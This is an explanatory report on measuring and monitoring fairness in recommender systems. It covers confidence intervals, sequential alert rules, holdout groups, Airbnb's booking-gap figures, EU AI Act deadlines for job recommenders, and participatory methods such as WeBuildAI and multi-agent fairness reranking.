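A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives similar answers for large groups but fails badly for small ones. If all 24 loans reached their full amount, the formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if a loan could never fall short. Wilson's interval would run from 86% to 100%.

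Both formulas assume that each loan succeeds or fails independently. But if a lending partner lists ten nearly identical loans on the same morning, they compete for the same lenders and may all do badly together. Staff can check for this in the past year's results. With independent loans and a rate of 85%, the weekly figure should have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation was 12 points, the intervals should be about 1.6 times as wide.

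### An alert rule that staff won't learn to ignore

An alert rule specifies which results someone has to investigate. A rule that raises an alarm whenever a region's weekly 95% interval excludes its baseline will produce false alarms, because such an interval excludes the true value about 5% of the time. With 40 regions, that is 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms in an average week, or about 100 a year, even if nothing has changed. After a few months of finding nothing, staff would probably stop investigating alarms.

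Staff could use a stricter test, dividing the 5% by 40 so that each region has only a 0.125% chance of a false alarm in any week. But the stricter test takes longer to detect a real problem. If a region's rate fell from 85% to 75%, staff would typically need about six weeks of loans to detect it, compared with about three under the original rule. Adding up several weeks also raises the risk of a false alarm, because one can occur each time staff check the growing total.

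Sequential tests are designed for people who check results as they come in. One version keeps a running score for each region, starting at 1. Staff decide in advance what size of drop they would want to know about, such as a fall to 75%. They then multiply the score after each loan by the probability of its result at a rate of 75%, divided by the probability at 85%:

- The loan reaches its full amount: 0.75 ÷ 0.85 = 0.88
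- The loan falls short: 0.25 ÷ 0.15 = 1.67

Failures raise the score and successes lower it. If the rate is still 85%, these effects balance, because 0.85 × (0.75 ÷ 0.85) + 0.15 × (0.25 ÷ 0.15) = 1. The expected score therefore stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often staff look. Four weeks with 18 successes out of 24 would give these scores:

| Week | Fully funded so far | Score |
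|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 24 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 36 of 48 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 54 of 72 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 72 of 96 | 25.7 |

The alarm goes off in the fourth week. If staff restart every region's score at 1 each quarter, they can expect at most two false alarms a quarter across the 40 regions, instead of about 26 under the original rule. Restarting also keeps a long good spell from pushing a score so low that a later drop takes months to show. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a quarter below 5%, staff would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 800, which would delay the small region's alarm to week nine.

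When a group is large, a drop may be too small to matter even though it is very unlikely to be chance, as when a region's rate falls from 85% to 84% over 10,000 loans. The rule can therefore also require a minimum drop, such as five percentage points. One expert interviewed for Smith's dissertation suggested basing such limits on the smallest difference that the people affected would notice.

### Investigating an alarm

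An alarm only shows that the number has moved. Staff can look for the reason by starting with the explanations that are cheapest to check:

1. **Data:** Did a log go missing, or did a lending partner send its loans late?
2. **Definition:** Did someone change what counts as a fully funded loan, or how long a listing stays up?
3. **Mix:** Are the loans larger than before, or is a different kind of lender visiting?
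4. **Configuration:** Did anyone change the model, the ranking weights or the page shortly before the drop?
5. **Stage:** Did exposure fall first, or did lenders see as many loans as before and choose fewer of them?

Staff can answer the second and fourth questions only if the organisation keeps a record of changes. Each entry should include the date, what changed, who approved it and which indicators they expected to move. Without that expectation, which is easy to leave out, staff can find a recent change that seems to explain almost any drop. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports more than 535 updates to the company's service in three years, or about one every two days. At that pace, some change will nearly always have come just before an alarm.

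Changes to the indicator itself belong in the same record. Suppose the site extends its listings from 30 days to 40 and starts counting loans that fill within 40 days. Staff could compute both the 30-day and 40-day rates for three months. If the 40-day rate is consistently three points higher, they will know that a three-point rise in the published series came from the new definition, not from better treatment of borrowers.

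### When the indicator moves but the algorithm doesn't

An indicator can change because different people start using the site. Suppose regular lenders make 20% of their contributions to region B, and newcomers make 5% of theirs. A television report then brings in a crowd of newcomers:

| | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions by regular lenders | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Contributions by newcomers | 2,000 | 12,000 |
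| Contributions to region B | 1,700 | 2,200 |
| Region B's share | 17% | 11% |

Region B's share has dropped by six percentage points, although the site hasn't changed its ranking and neither kind of lender has changed its habits. Region B receives more contributions than before. Staff can find the cause by applying the old mix of lenders to the new month's habits, which gives 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%, the same share as before. The whole drop therefore comes from the change in who is lending.

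A recommender can also change its own results, because it learns from how people react to its recommendations. If region B gets slightly fewer clicks one week by chance, the model may rank its loans a little lower. Fewer lenders then see them, so region B gets fewer clicks again. Suppose two equally appealing regions start with 52% and 48% of the exposure, and each weekly retraining widens the gap by a fifth. After ten weeks, the gap has grown from 4 percentage points to about 25. The record of changes would show nothing unusual, since nobody changed the settings.

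A holdout group helps to separate these causes. It is a random sample of users, perhaps 5%, who keep getting an earlier version of the recommender while everyone else gets the current one. New users also have to be assigned at random, so that both groups have a similar mix of people. If region B's share falls from 17% to 11% in both groups, the cause probably lies outside the recommender. If it falls for most users but stays at 17% in the holdout group, the difference comes from the current version, either because someone changed it or because of what it has learned since.

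The holdout group must be large enough to give a useful estimate. If its members make 1,000 contributions in a month, a share of 11% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. They may also get worse recommendations, so the site should replace them from time to time.

A holdout group of lenders cannot measure the funding rate properly, because lenders in both groups contribute to the same loans, as they did in Kiva's carousel test. It will also miss any bias that the earlier version had. The site could look for that bias by filling a few places on the page with randomly chosen loans. If lenders choose region B's loans as often as others when both appear at random, but the model ranks region B's loans low, the model has probably underestimated their appeal.

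For a planned change, an experiment is more informative than a before-and-after comparison. The site can show the new ranking to a random half of its users for a few weeks and compare region B's share of contributions in the two halves. The television report would affect both halves equally, so staff wouldn't mistake its effect for the new ranking's.

### Why the work often doesn't get done

A company can have a fairness team and still struggle to follow the same indicator for two years. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues describe interviews with 11 engineers and researchers who build recommenders at seven large technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. The interviews took place in 2022. From the answers, the researchers pieced together how fairness usually enters the work:

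| Stage | Work on fairness | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Getting and preparing data | Lawyers rule out certain data, and engineers write first metrics based on where they suspect unfairness | Engineers, legal team and data team |
| Building and checking the model | Engineers test the metrics and search by hand for unexpected results | Engineers |
| Testing and running the model with real users | The fairness team gives feedback, and engineers write more metrics as new problems appear | Engineers and fairness team |

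The fairness team usually gets involved at the last stage, when changes are hardest to make. Most of the engineers could decide for themselves whether to act on its feedback. One said they would normally just remove a single feature if the fairness team asked, but anything that took a lot of work would need a broader discussion.

The engineers typically started with metrics from earlier projects and had written more than five new ones by the end. New metrics are understandable because some problems appear only when people use the system, but if every project invents its own, nobody can compare this year's system with last year's. Half of those interviewed also had trouble reusing old metrics. One could find the code and its comments, but not enough context to know whether the code was safe to use. A written specification like Larkfield's, with a population, a time window and a named owner,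 would have provided much of the missing context.

The engineers also faced far more groups than any alert rule could handle. Two mentioned having thousands of groups, and one of them said most of the training data was too sparse to enforce fairness between groups.

Everyone interviewed spent 10% or less of their time on fairness and more than half on building and checking models. When a recommender goes down, somebody has to fix it immediately, but the engineers didn't consider fairness problems equally urgent. One wanted more time for fairness but thought the division made sense because improving the "important" metrics had more impact for the company.

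The same engineers praised their legal teams for getting involved early and giving clear instructions. "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no,'" one said. An alert rule could give fairness feedback some of the same clarity, since engineers would know in advance which results require a response and who must respond.

Yan and colleagues interviewed eleven people, too few to represent the industry, and none of them came from the fairness or legal teams. The interviewees' companies may also have changed since 2022. People who volunteer for such a study probably care more about fairness than their colleagues do, so the typical engineer may spend even less time on it than the interviewees did.

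Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, found similar obstacles in interviews with 21 fairness experts from universities and companies. The experts described three constraints: fairness competes with other interests, the people who evaluate it often lack power or data, and they need support from managers. Evaluators respond by "satisficing", or settling for a result that is good enough.

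Smith's dissertation describes a product team with no spare time asking evaluators to come back in three to six months. It also describes evaluators choosing simple metrics because executives understand them, or using the Gini coefficient because they have no demographic data. One participant warned that a budget or a data contract can disappear unexpectedly, which would end any indicator that relied on it. An organisation should therefore prefer an indicator it can compute from its own data to a slightly better one that depends on an outside supplier.

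Three participants described improving fairness without setting a minimum level for it. They make the system as fair as they can while keeping a business metric, such as engagement, from falling by more than a fixed amount. This is a practical way to get a change approved, but it protects only the business metric, so fairness could decline a little with every release without anyone breaking a rule. A fairness alert would at least require someone to explain the decline.

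Some useful checks take only a few minutes. One expert recommended writing down what a rise or fall in the metric would mean to a stakeholder, then asking how the metric could improve without advancing the original goal. Staff who asked the second question about Meta's variance measure might have noticed that showing ads to fewer people could improve it.

### Airbnb's booking gap

Airbnb, the holiday rental company, has published one of the few fairness indicators that can be compared across years. Its booking success rate is the percentage of times that a guest in the United States who clicks "Reserve" gets a confirmed booking. The rate depends partly on whether hosts accept guests, so it does not directly measure how Airbnb ranks homes. But anyone tracking an indicator for a recommender would have the same problems interpreting it.

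Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022) reports that Airbnb determined guests' race from first names and profile photos instead of relying on guests to state it, using a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests from 2021. This method suits the purpose fairly well, because a host who discriminates reacts to the race he or she perceives. The failure rates and their ratio below are calculated from the published success rates.

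| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, guests perceived to be Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Success rate, guests perceived to be white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Failure rate, guests perceived to be Black | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Failure rate, guests perceived to be white | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Ratio of failure rates | 1.46 | 1.37 |

Airbnb points out that the gap nearly halved, but booking attempts by Black guests were still 37% more likely to fail than those by white guests, compared with 46% in 2021. Much of the narrowing came from a general improvement. White guests' failure rate fell by 36%, and if Black guests' rate had fallen by the same proportion, the gap would have shrunk to about 1.7 points. Only the last 0.3 points came from a faster improvement for Black guests. The general improvement is still valuable because more people in every group got the booking they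 wanted.

Airbnb's staff also used the data to look for causes. They found that Black and Latino guests were less likely to have reviews from earlier stays, and that guests with reviews had more success. The company then made it easier for people who travel together to receive reviews, even if someone else made the booking. It also let more guests book instantly, without a host's approval, and made waiting requests more visible to hosts so that fewer went unanswered.

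It is much less clear how far these changes narrowed the gap. Airbnb's report compares two years and gives no figures for a holdout group, so a change in the mix of guests, hosts or destinations could explain part of the result. In December 2024 the company credited several factors, including initiatives from the previous 18 months. That period began around June 2023, so those initiatives could have affected only about the second half of the 2023 figures. Quarterly figures would show whether the gap narrowed after each change or had already been closing.

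Airbnb's earlier update gives a 2021 success rate of 94.4% for Latino guests, while its 2024 report and Fortune both give 93.4%. The higher figure is probably a typing error, but it matters because it would put Latino guests ahead of white guests. A dated list of corrections next to the series would show which figure is correct.

No later figures appear to be public, so the series has two data points. An organisation that wants outsiders to follow its progress should set a publication schedule in advance, which would also make it harder to publish only in good years.

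### What EU law will require of job recommenders

The European Union's 2024 AI Act will make some monitoring compulsory for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many recruitment systems. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act · Article 72* explains that the company responsible for such a system must collect and review data on how it performs in use, and act on the findings. The Act calls this company the "provider", but "developer" is clearer here because the providers in a job recommender are the people or employers it recommends.

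The requirement isn't in force for job recommenders yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable, and National Law Review reports that the start date for employment systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans |
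| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules start to apply to recruitment systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply, including older ones |

If the Commission takes until its deadline to issue the template, developers will have three months before the rules apply. A private company's system already on the market by 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. Routine retraining probably won't count as a significant change, but replacing a multi-stage recommender with a single model, as Netflix has done, might.

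The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of job recommenders that are high-risk and others that are not. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 June 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), so the details could change.

| System | Classification in the draft |
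|---|---|
| Ranks candidates for recruiters | High-risk |
| Helps an employment agency match people with vacancies, including by suggesting vacancies to jobseekers | High-risk |
| Chooses which social media users see a job advertisement, based on their characteristics and browsing | High-risk |
| Ranks self-employed people, such as those offering household services, for customers | High-risk |
| Ranks vacancies for a jobseeker who runs the tool and is the only one to see the results | Not high-risk |

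Jobindex's candidate recommender closely resembles the first example. Its recruiters make the final choice, but the draft says that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose and so doesn't affect whether the system is high-risk. A commercial job site that recommends vacancies to its visitors is harder to classify, because it resembles both the employment agency and the jobseeker's own tool.

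The European Union's amended law also gives more organisations a legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Developers of high-risk systems already had this basis. It now extends to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. They may use such data only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. An employer or a music service might therefore be able to compare ethnic groups lawfully, but it would not have general permission to collect everyone's ethnicity.

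The EU's AI Office will supervise the developers of systems that belong to very large online platforms. The Act doesn't prescribe a fairness metric, time window or alert rule, so each developer will have to choose and defend its own. A developer that wants a full year of baseline data before the rules apply needs to start collecting it in December 2026.

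## Do indicators help staff decide how to configure the system?

A company can comply with a monitoring rule by collecting figures that nobody uses, but an indicator is useful only if it informs choices about the recommender, such as how much variety each user sees. Several departments usually share those choices, and they may disagree about what fairness means. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues, who drew up the nine indicators from workshops with Kiva's staff, argue that the departments can still work together if the indicators serve as boundary objects, which different groups can share while interpreting them differently.

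### What counts as a boundary object

The term "boundary object" dates from 1989, when *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, by Star and Griesemer, described how a zoology museum in Berkeley operated between 1907 and 1939. The museum's scientists depended on amateur collectors, who had their own reasons for taking part. The two groups cooperated through things that both could use. *Boundary Objects*, an online guide to the idea, lists specimens, field notes, standardised forms and the state of California itself as examples. The collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps divided the state into ecological zones. Both kinds of map had the same outline, so collectors and biologists could discuss the same place despite their different interests.

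A boundary object therefore has to be flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, and stable enough for everyone to recognise as the same thing. An indicator can be both. If a region's share of exposure falls, two teams at Kiva could start from that same figure and use it differently. The partnerships staff might break it down by lending partner, while the staff who look after lenders might check whether people still click on the region's loans.

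Star later worried that people were using the term too loosely. In a message to an academic mailing list, *some thoughts on boundary objects*, Star (1997) wrote that the idea works best for arrangements between communities over a fairly long period, and doesn't help much with a single remark or with something as vast as world peace. In *This is Not a Boundary Object*, Star (2010) added that many writers had focused on flexible interpretation and neglected the rest of the idea, including the work the groups need to do together.

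By that standard, a promise to be "fair" isn't a boundary object just because every department reads it differently, and neither is a dashboard that all staff look at but don't work with. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, another guide, suggests that people who deliberately create boundary objects may struggle because they focus on the object rather than the process that produces it. Kiva would have to build both the dashboard and a habit of using the indicators.

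### The case for sharing indicators

Arguments about configuration tend to mix facts with values. One employee says lenders won't support loans from a certain region, and another says Kiva owes those borrowers a chance. Staff can check the first statement because it is a prediction, but the second is a value judgment. If they accept the same figures, they can stop arguing about the prediction and discuss what Kiva owes to whom. They don't need to agree on a definition of fairness first, because each can point to the figure that matters most to them.

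Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues say the goal is understanding and a productive next step, not complete agreement. In one of their examples, staff look at how borrowers' photos relate to funding. Employees who work with borrowers could explain how hard it is to get a good photo, and those who work with lenders could explain which images lenders respond to.

The Kiva study did not test this proposal. The workshop participants never saw any results, so nobody yet knows whether Kiva's departments would argue less, decide faster or choose differently if they had the indicators.

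Kiva could test whether indicators help with fairly little effort. It could give several small groups of staff the same proposed change, show the indicators to a random half of the groups, and then ask everyone to state the strongest objection from another department. The results would support the argument for indicators if the groups that saw them described their colleagues' concerns more accurately, but not if those groups merely quoted the figure that suited their own department.

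### An invented meeting

The invented microlending site with 40 regions shows each lender a list of ten recommended loans. One of the ten is now unlike anything the lender has supported, and a proposed setting would raise that to three. The site tries the setting on a random half of its lenders for three months, with 20,000 new lenders in each half. Before the test, staff named ten regions as neglected because people there have the least access to banks.

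| Indicator | Old setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected regions' share of exposure | 8% | 14% |
| Neglected regions' share of contributions | 9% | 13% |
| New lenders who lend again (conversion) | 30% | 28% |
| Total contributions | $1,000,000 | $960,000 |
| Contributions to neglected regions | $90,000 | $124,800 |
| Contributions to all other regions | $910,000 | $835,200 |

The head of partnerships wants the new setting because it sends more money to neglected regions. The head of lender relations objects that losing lenders will eventually hurt every borrower, including those in the neglected regions.

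The figures considerably weaken that objection. Neglected regions now receive 13% of contributions instead of 9%, so they gain unless total lending falls by more than 31% (1 − 9 ÷ 13). In the test it fell by 4%. The loss may grow, since the missing lenders might have gone on lending for years, but it would have to grow nearly eightfold to cancel the gain.

The neglected regions gained $34,800, and the other regions lost $74,800. No indicator can settle whether that exchange is fair, because people could agree on every number in the table and still have different priorities. Someone who wants to get as much money as possible to borrowers overall would keep the old setting, while someone who puts people shut out of finance first might accept the loss.

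The missing $74,800 may have left loans in other regions unfunded, or those loans may have been funded a few days later. Like Kiva's carousel test, this test can't show which happened, because both groups of lenders fund the same loans.

Looking at the table may also suggest an option that nobody brought to the meeting. Conversion concerns new lenders, so the site could keep the old setting until someone has lent twice and widen the range after that. This might avoid most of the loss of new lenders, though it would need its own test. Suppose the managing director chooses it as a trial. The record should include more than the new setting:

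| Entry | What staff write down |
|---|---|
| Decision | Three unfamiliar loans in ten for people who have lent at least twice, one in ten for everyone else |
| Evidence | The table above, with the margin of error (conversion fell by 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points) |
| Value judgement | The site accepts less money for other regions in order to reach borrowers with the least access to banks |
| Objection | Lender relations expects returning lenders to drift away too |
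| Still unknown | Whether loans in other regions went unfunded or filled later |
| Decided by | The managing director, by name |
| Review | After three months, or sooner if returning lenders' contributions fall by more than 5% |

Staff could easily leave the value judgement out of the record, because it seems obvious by the end of the meeting. Someone reading the record two years later might then think the decision followed from the data alone. A new director who disagrees should be able to see that the choice was a matter of priorities and reopen it without having to find a mistake in the calculations.

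### Whether people understand the figures

The meeting works only if everyone can read the table. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people without technical training understand fairness figures. With help from human resources (HR) specialists, the researchers built FairAware, a dashboard that reports on a recommender that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The data describes 10,000 invented candidates. The researchers put common biases into it, such as bias by age and gender, so they could check people's answers.

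FairAware gives four measures for each group of candidates:

| Name in FairAware | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Group balance | How far the group's rate of vacancy suggestions is from the average rate |
| Impact ratio | The group's rate divided by the rate of the most favoured group, with values below 0.8 as the usual warning sign |
| Consistency | How often similar candidates get the same recommendation |
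| What-if fairness | The share of candidates whose recommendation would change if, for example, their recorded gender changed |

The dashboard combines the four into an overall fairness score, using weights that each user can set. The researchers recruited 70 people online, 35 HR workers and 35 job seekers. After a tutorial, each person had to name the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic of their choice, set the weights to match their idea of fairness, and look for a possible cause of the bias. These tasks took about 17 minutes on average.

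Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group. Another 14 gave wrong answers, and 14 gave unclear ones, typically naming a characteristic such as gender instead of a group such as women. People who spent longer on the task did better, and those who succeeded were somewhat younger.

Everyone also took a nine-question test of understanding before and after the tasks. The median score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%. Neither test score predicted who would find the right group. The dashboard shows the groups with the worst scores on its home page, so people could pick one out without knowing what those scores meant.

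People were also poor judges of their own understanding. How well they felt they understood the dashboard correlated only weakly with how well they did on the second test (0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that people rank in exactly the same order on both). Felt understanding correlated more strongly with previous familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51). The HR employees did no better than the job seekers on any of these measures.

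The page for setting the weights is the closest thing in the study to configuring a system, and people disagreed about it most. Fourteen named it the most helpful page because changing a weight showed them how the overall score worked. Eleven named it the least helpful, generally because they hadn't had time to absorb the measures before having to adjust them.

The median of 43.2% is hard to interpret on its own. No established test of this kind existed, so Verheyden and colleagues wrote one, deliberately made some questions hard, and gave most of the marks for understanding FairAware's overall score. Someone could do badly on it and still understand a simpler indicator, such as the share of a region's loans that lenders fully fund. The weak link between perceived and actual understanding is more worrying, because it suggests the most confident person in a meeting may not be the one who read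 the figures correctly.

The researchers warn that such a person could steer a group towards the wrong conclusion. They misread an indicator in their own example, which shows how easily this happens. They describe someone who mistakenly believes that a high impact ratio means the algorithm is fair, but their dashboard defines a high ratio as the good result and a low one as the warning sign.

They suggest short quizzes, with more weight given to the opinions of people who understand the measures. The quizzes are a good idea. Before the meeting about unfamiliar loans, the site could ask everyone whether the 14% refers to loans, money or attention, and explain the answer to those who get it wrong. Giving more weight to the opinions of people who pass is riskier, because a borrower might misread a ratio and still know better than anyone in the room what a delayed loan does to a business. Using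 the quiz only to decide what to explain would be safer.

The study also can't show what happens after the first session. Kiva's staff would look at the same few figures every month, about a service they know well, and their decisions would have consequences. With practice, they might become much better at reading the figures, or they might only become more confident. FairAware's users also worked alone, so they couldn't correct or spread each other's mistakes. Verheyden and colleagues recommend holding several short sessions and treating the results of a single session as preliminary.

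### Combining people's priorities by vote

A discussion can leave everyone better informed without changing the setting, so researchers have looked for ways to turn people's priorities directly into a ranking. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, in *WeBuildAI* (2019). When a shop has spare food, a dispatcher at the nonprofit chooses an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer delivers it. The dispatchers had been giving 70% of donations to 20% of the organisations.

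Over a year, the researchers worked with staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations to build an algorithm that recommends recipients to the dispatcher:

1. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. A machine learning model estimated how much each factor mattered to that person.
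2. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Fifteen people later compared their two models, and ten of them preferred the one that the software had learned from their choices.
3. For every donation, each person's model ranks all the organisations that could take it.
4. The Borda rule combines the rankings. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place earns one and a third place earns none.
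5. The dispatcher sees the top twelve, with each stakeholder group's average ranking, and makes the final choice.

Participants wanted some groups to have more say than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. An invented donation shows how much this split can matter. To keep the example simple, everyone within a group agrees.

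| | Nearby pantry | Distant shelter | After-school club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's ranking | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Recipient organisations' ranking | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Volunteers' ranking | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Donors' ranking | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| **Points with 46, 24, 19 and 11 votes** | **141** | **135** | **24** |
| **Points with 25 votes each** | **125** | **150** | **25** |

The pantry wins under the participants' weights, and the shelter wins if every group counts equally. Nobody's opinion about food donations has changed.

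The researchers then ran the combined models on 1,760 past donations. The Gini coefficient for donations across recipient organisations was 0.42, compared with 0.68 for the dispatchers' actual choices. The median recipient was in an area with a poverty rate of 21.6%, up from 18.3%, and the median trip was 5.5 miles, down from 6.15.

These are good results, but they don't show that participation caused them. The study compared the algorithm with random selection and with busy people who often chose for convenience. An algorithm that the staff had designed alone might have done just as well, because it too would have considered every organisation each time. The test also used old records, so no volunteer had to accept the new trips. The researchers had not yet put the system into use.

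The effects on participants are more relevant to the argument for shared indicators. Staff learned from the models that some colleagues favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones. They had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave recipients' needs equal weight. One employee wondered whether staff had been hearing mainly from people who complained. This is some of the best available evidence that putting priorities into a common form helps groups notice where they differ.

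Noticing a difference in priorities doesn't always build trust. One volunteer saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair, but she trusted the organisation less.

The way preferences were elicited also affected the answers. One employee thought about daily operations and favoured short trips when she compared pairs of recipients, but favoured poorer areas when she wrote a scoring rule. She eventually chose the model based on the pairs because she found it more practical. An organisation that uses only one of these methods may therefore mistake an effect of the method for a settled preference.

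### Fairness agents

WeBuildAI keeps each person's priorities the same from one donation to the next, unless the person updates the model. Another approach adjusts the recommendations according to how each fairness indicator has been doing recently. Burke, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-agent Social Choice for Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation*, propose a set of "fairness agents", small programs that each handle one concern, such as recommending enough loans in Africa. An agent computes three things:

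- **Evaluation:** how fair recent recommendations have been on this concern, from 0 (totally unfair) to 1 (fair).
- **Compatibility:** how open the current user is likely to be to the items that the agent promotes, judging by past choices.
- **Preference:** a score for each item, which is higher if recommending the item would help.

When a lender arrives, the system first decides which agents take part. One method is a lottery in which an agent's chance is proportional to (1 − evaluation) × compatibility². Suppose the evaluation is 0.5 for health loans and 0.25 for African loans, and the lender's compatibility is 0.8 with the first and 0.4 with the second. The products are 0.32 and 0.12, so the health agent has a 73% chance of selection, even though African loans have the lower evaluation. The lottery makes the system more likely to promote African loans to lenders who might want them.

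The system then combines the chosen agent's scores with the recommender's. Aird, Farastu and colleagues, in *Dynamic Fairness-Aware Recommendation through Multi-Agent Social Choice*, work through an example in which the recommender counts for 75% and the health agent for 25%. The lender sees three loans. These are four of the six candidates:

| Loan | Recommender's score | Health agent's score | Combined score |
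|---|---|---|---|
| Health, Central America | 0.30 | 1 | 0.475 |
| Clothing, Middle East | 0.60 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Clothing, Central America | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Health, Africa | 0 | 1 | 0.250 |

The Central American health loan rises from joint third to first. The list contains no African loan, so the evaluation for Africa drops. When the next lender arrives, the system selects the Africa agent, and an African loan takes third place. When a third lender arrives, every concern in the example has an evaluation of 1, so no agent takes part and the system shows the recommender's own list unchanged.

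*Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* tested several versions with artificial data and Kiva's 2017 lending records. The Kiva test covered 4,005 lenders and used two agents, one for a loan-size category that made up about 4% of loans and one for the countries with the lowest funding rates. Adding up the scores, as in the table, kept the recommendations closest to what lenders liked but improved fairness least. Copeland's rule, which ranks items by how many others they beat one to one, generally did the opposite. When every agent took part with a small weight, the recommender outweighed them under some of the rules.

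In an artificial test, the most obvious method, always choosing the agent that is furthest behind, gave the first group of users recommendations that largely ignored their tastes. These users had little interest in the items that one agent promoted, but the system kept selecting that agent, which left the other with few turns. Fairness was still higher than with a method that shared the turns.

The researchers call this work "very preliminary". Both agents used the same kind of measure, and no real lender saw the lists. Burke and colleagues aim only to improve on what the recommender would do alone, not to reach a perfect score on every concern. Setting up the agents also takes work. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) left the method out of its comparisons because each concern would have needed its own function,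 designed and calibrated separately for each of four datasets.

People still make the value judgements, but less visibly, through the weights and targets they choose. If the recommender in the example counted for 90% instead of 75%, the health loan would stay in third place. Targets matter just as much. If African loans get 10% of the places, raising the target from 20% to 40% lowers the evaluation from 0.5 to 0.25, so the agent takes part more often. Aird and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the agents' evaluations are comparable. People at the invented meeting would have to debate questions such as whether 0.5 for health is as bad as 0.5 for Africa.

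Letting an indicator control the ranking also removes the conversation that boundary objects are meant to support. Staff who discuss a flawed indicator every month may notice the flaw, whereas an agent would apply it to the recommendation lists thousands of times a day. Agents can act only on problems that a different ranking would fix, so they can't answer an appeal or rewrite a demeaning description.

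### Who chooses the indicators

The people who choose the indicators influence the decision before the meeting starts. The table in the invented meeting contained figures for regions and lenders, so the managers argued about regions and lenders. Nobody would have known if the new setting had made men wait longer for loans than women.

doc.surf's *boundary object* cites Isto Huvila, who studied archaeological reports and argued that creating a boundary object is always partly an exercise of power, so the result is never politically neutral. Star saw a related risk once such an object is in use. In a passage that Moore quotes from her 2010 paper, she observed that people, "often administrators or regulatory agencies", try to standardise boundary objects over time. Managers have good reason to fix an indicator's definition, but one that suits head office may replace the versions that individual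 teams found useful.

Inviting people to take part doesn't necessarily give them power over these choices. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI and found that most projects asked people about particular details without letting them make the key design decisions. *WeBuildAI* went further by letting participants decide how much each factor and group should count. But the researchers chose the final list of factors, keeping those that people had mentioned most often and that had reliable data. The people who eat the donated food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that the nonprofit had no contact details for these people, who generally knew little about how the service worked, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Kiva's workshops left out borrowers for similar reasons.

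*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a paper on algorithms that assign students to schools, makes the more basic objection that collecting individual preferences may hold back social justice. A parent can rank the schools on a form but cannot use the ranking to say that every neighbourhood should have a good school. Similarly, a borrower who had to choose between one and three unfamiliar loans in ten could not say that the site lists too many loans for its lenders to fund.

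A reasonable reply to these objections is that an organisation has to configure its recommender somehow, and doing it without indicators doesn't make the process more democratic. Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue favoured a fifth of the organisations without ever deciding to. *WeBuildAI* attributes this to habits such as remembering the places that had recently received food. Publishing a list of indicators at least gives outsiders something specific to object to.

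Kiva's employees will also act on the indicators, so it is reasonable for them to write the first version, but others should be able to change it later. Kiva could make a table listing, for each stakeholder, which indicator would get worse if a change to the system harmed them. An empty row would mean the indicators had missed that stakeholder. Kiva could then ask a sample of borrowers what belongs in their row.

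The school objection is harder to answer, because no choice of indicators will lead the organisation to ask a question it doesn't want to consider. Staff can give people a chance to raise such questions by asking what they would change before showing them the options, and by recording the answers that don't fit any setting.

A dashboard can't make the decision for staff either. Nearly all the participants in *WeBuildAI* were glad that a dispatcher made the final choice, partly because a person may know things that the data leaves out. One employee gave the example of a recipient who loves peaches and makes peach pies. A recommender produces too many lists for anyone to check each one, so its staff have to choose targets, weights and settings instead. Someone with the authority to change those settings should be responsible for each choice.

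Teams with very little time for fairness work need to know whether the indicators influence configuration choices at all. Before each meeting, staff could write down which option they prefer, then look at the figures and record whether anyone changed their mind. If every decision over a year matches what staff preferred beforehand, the indicators probably aren't helping them decide, and the team should replace some indicators or spend the time on something else.
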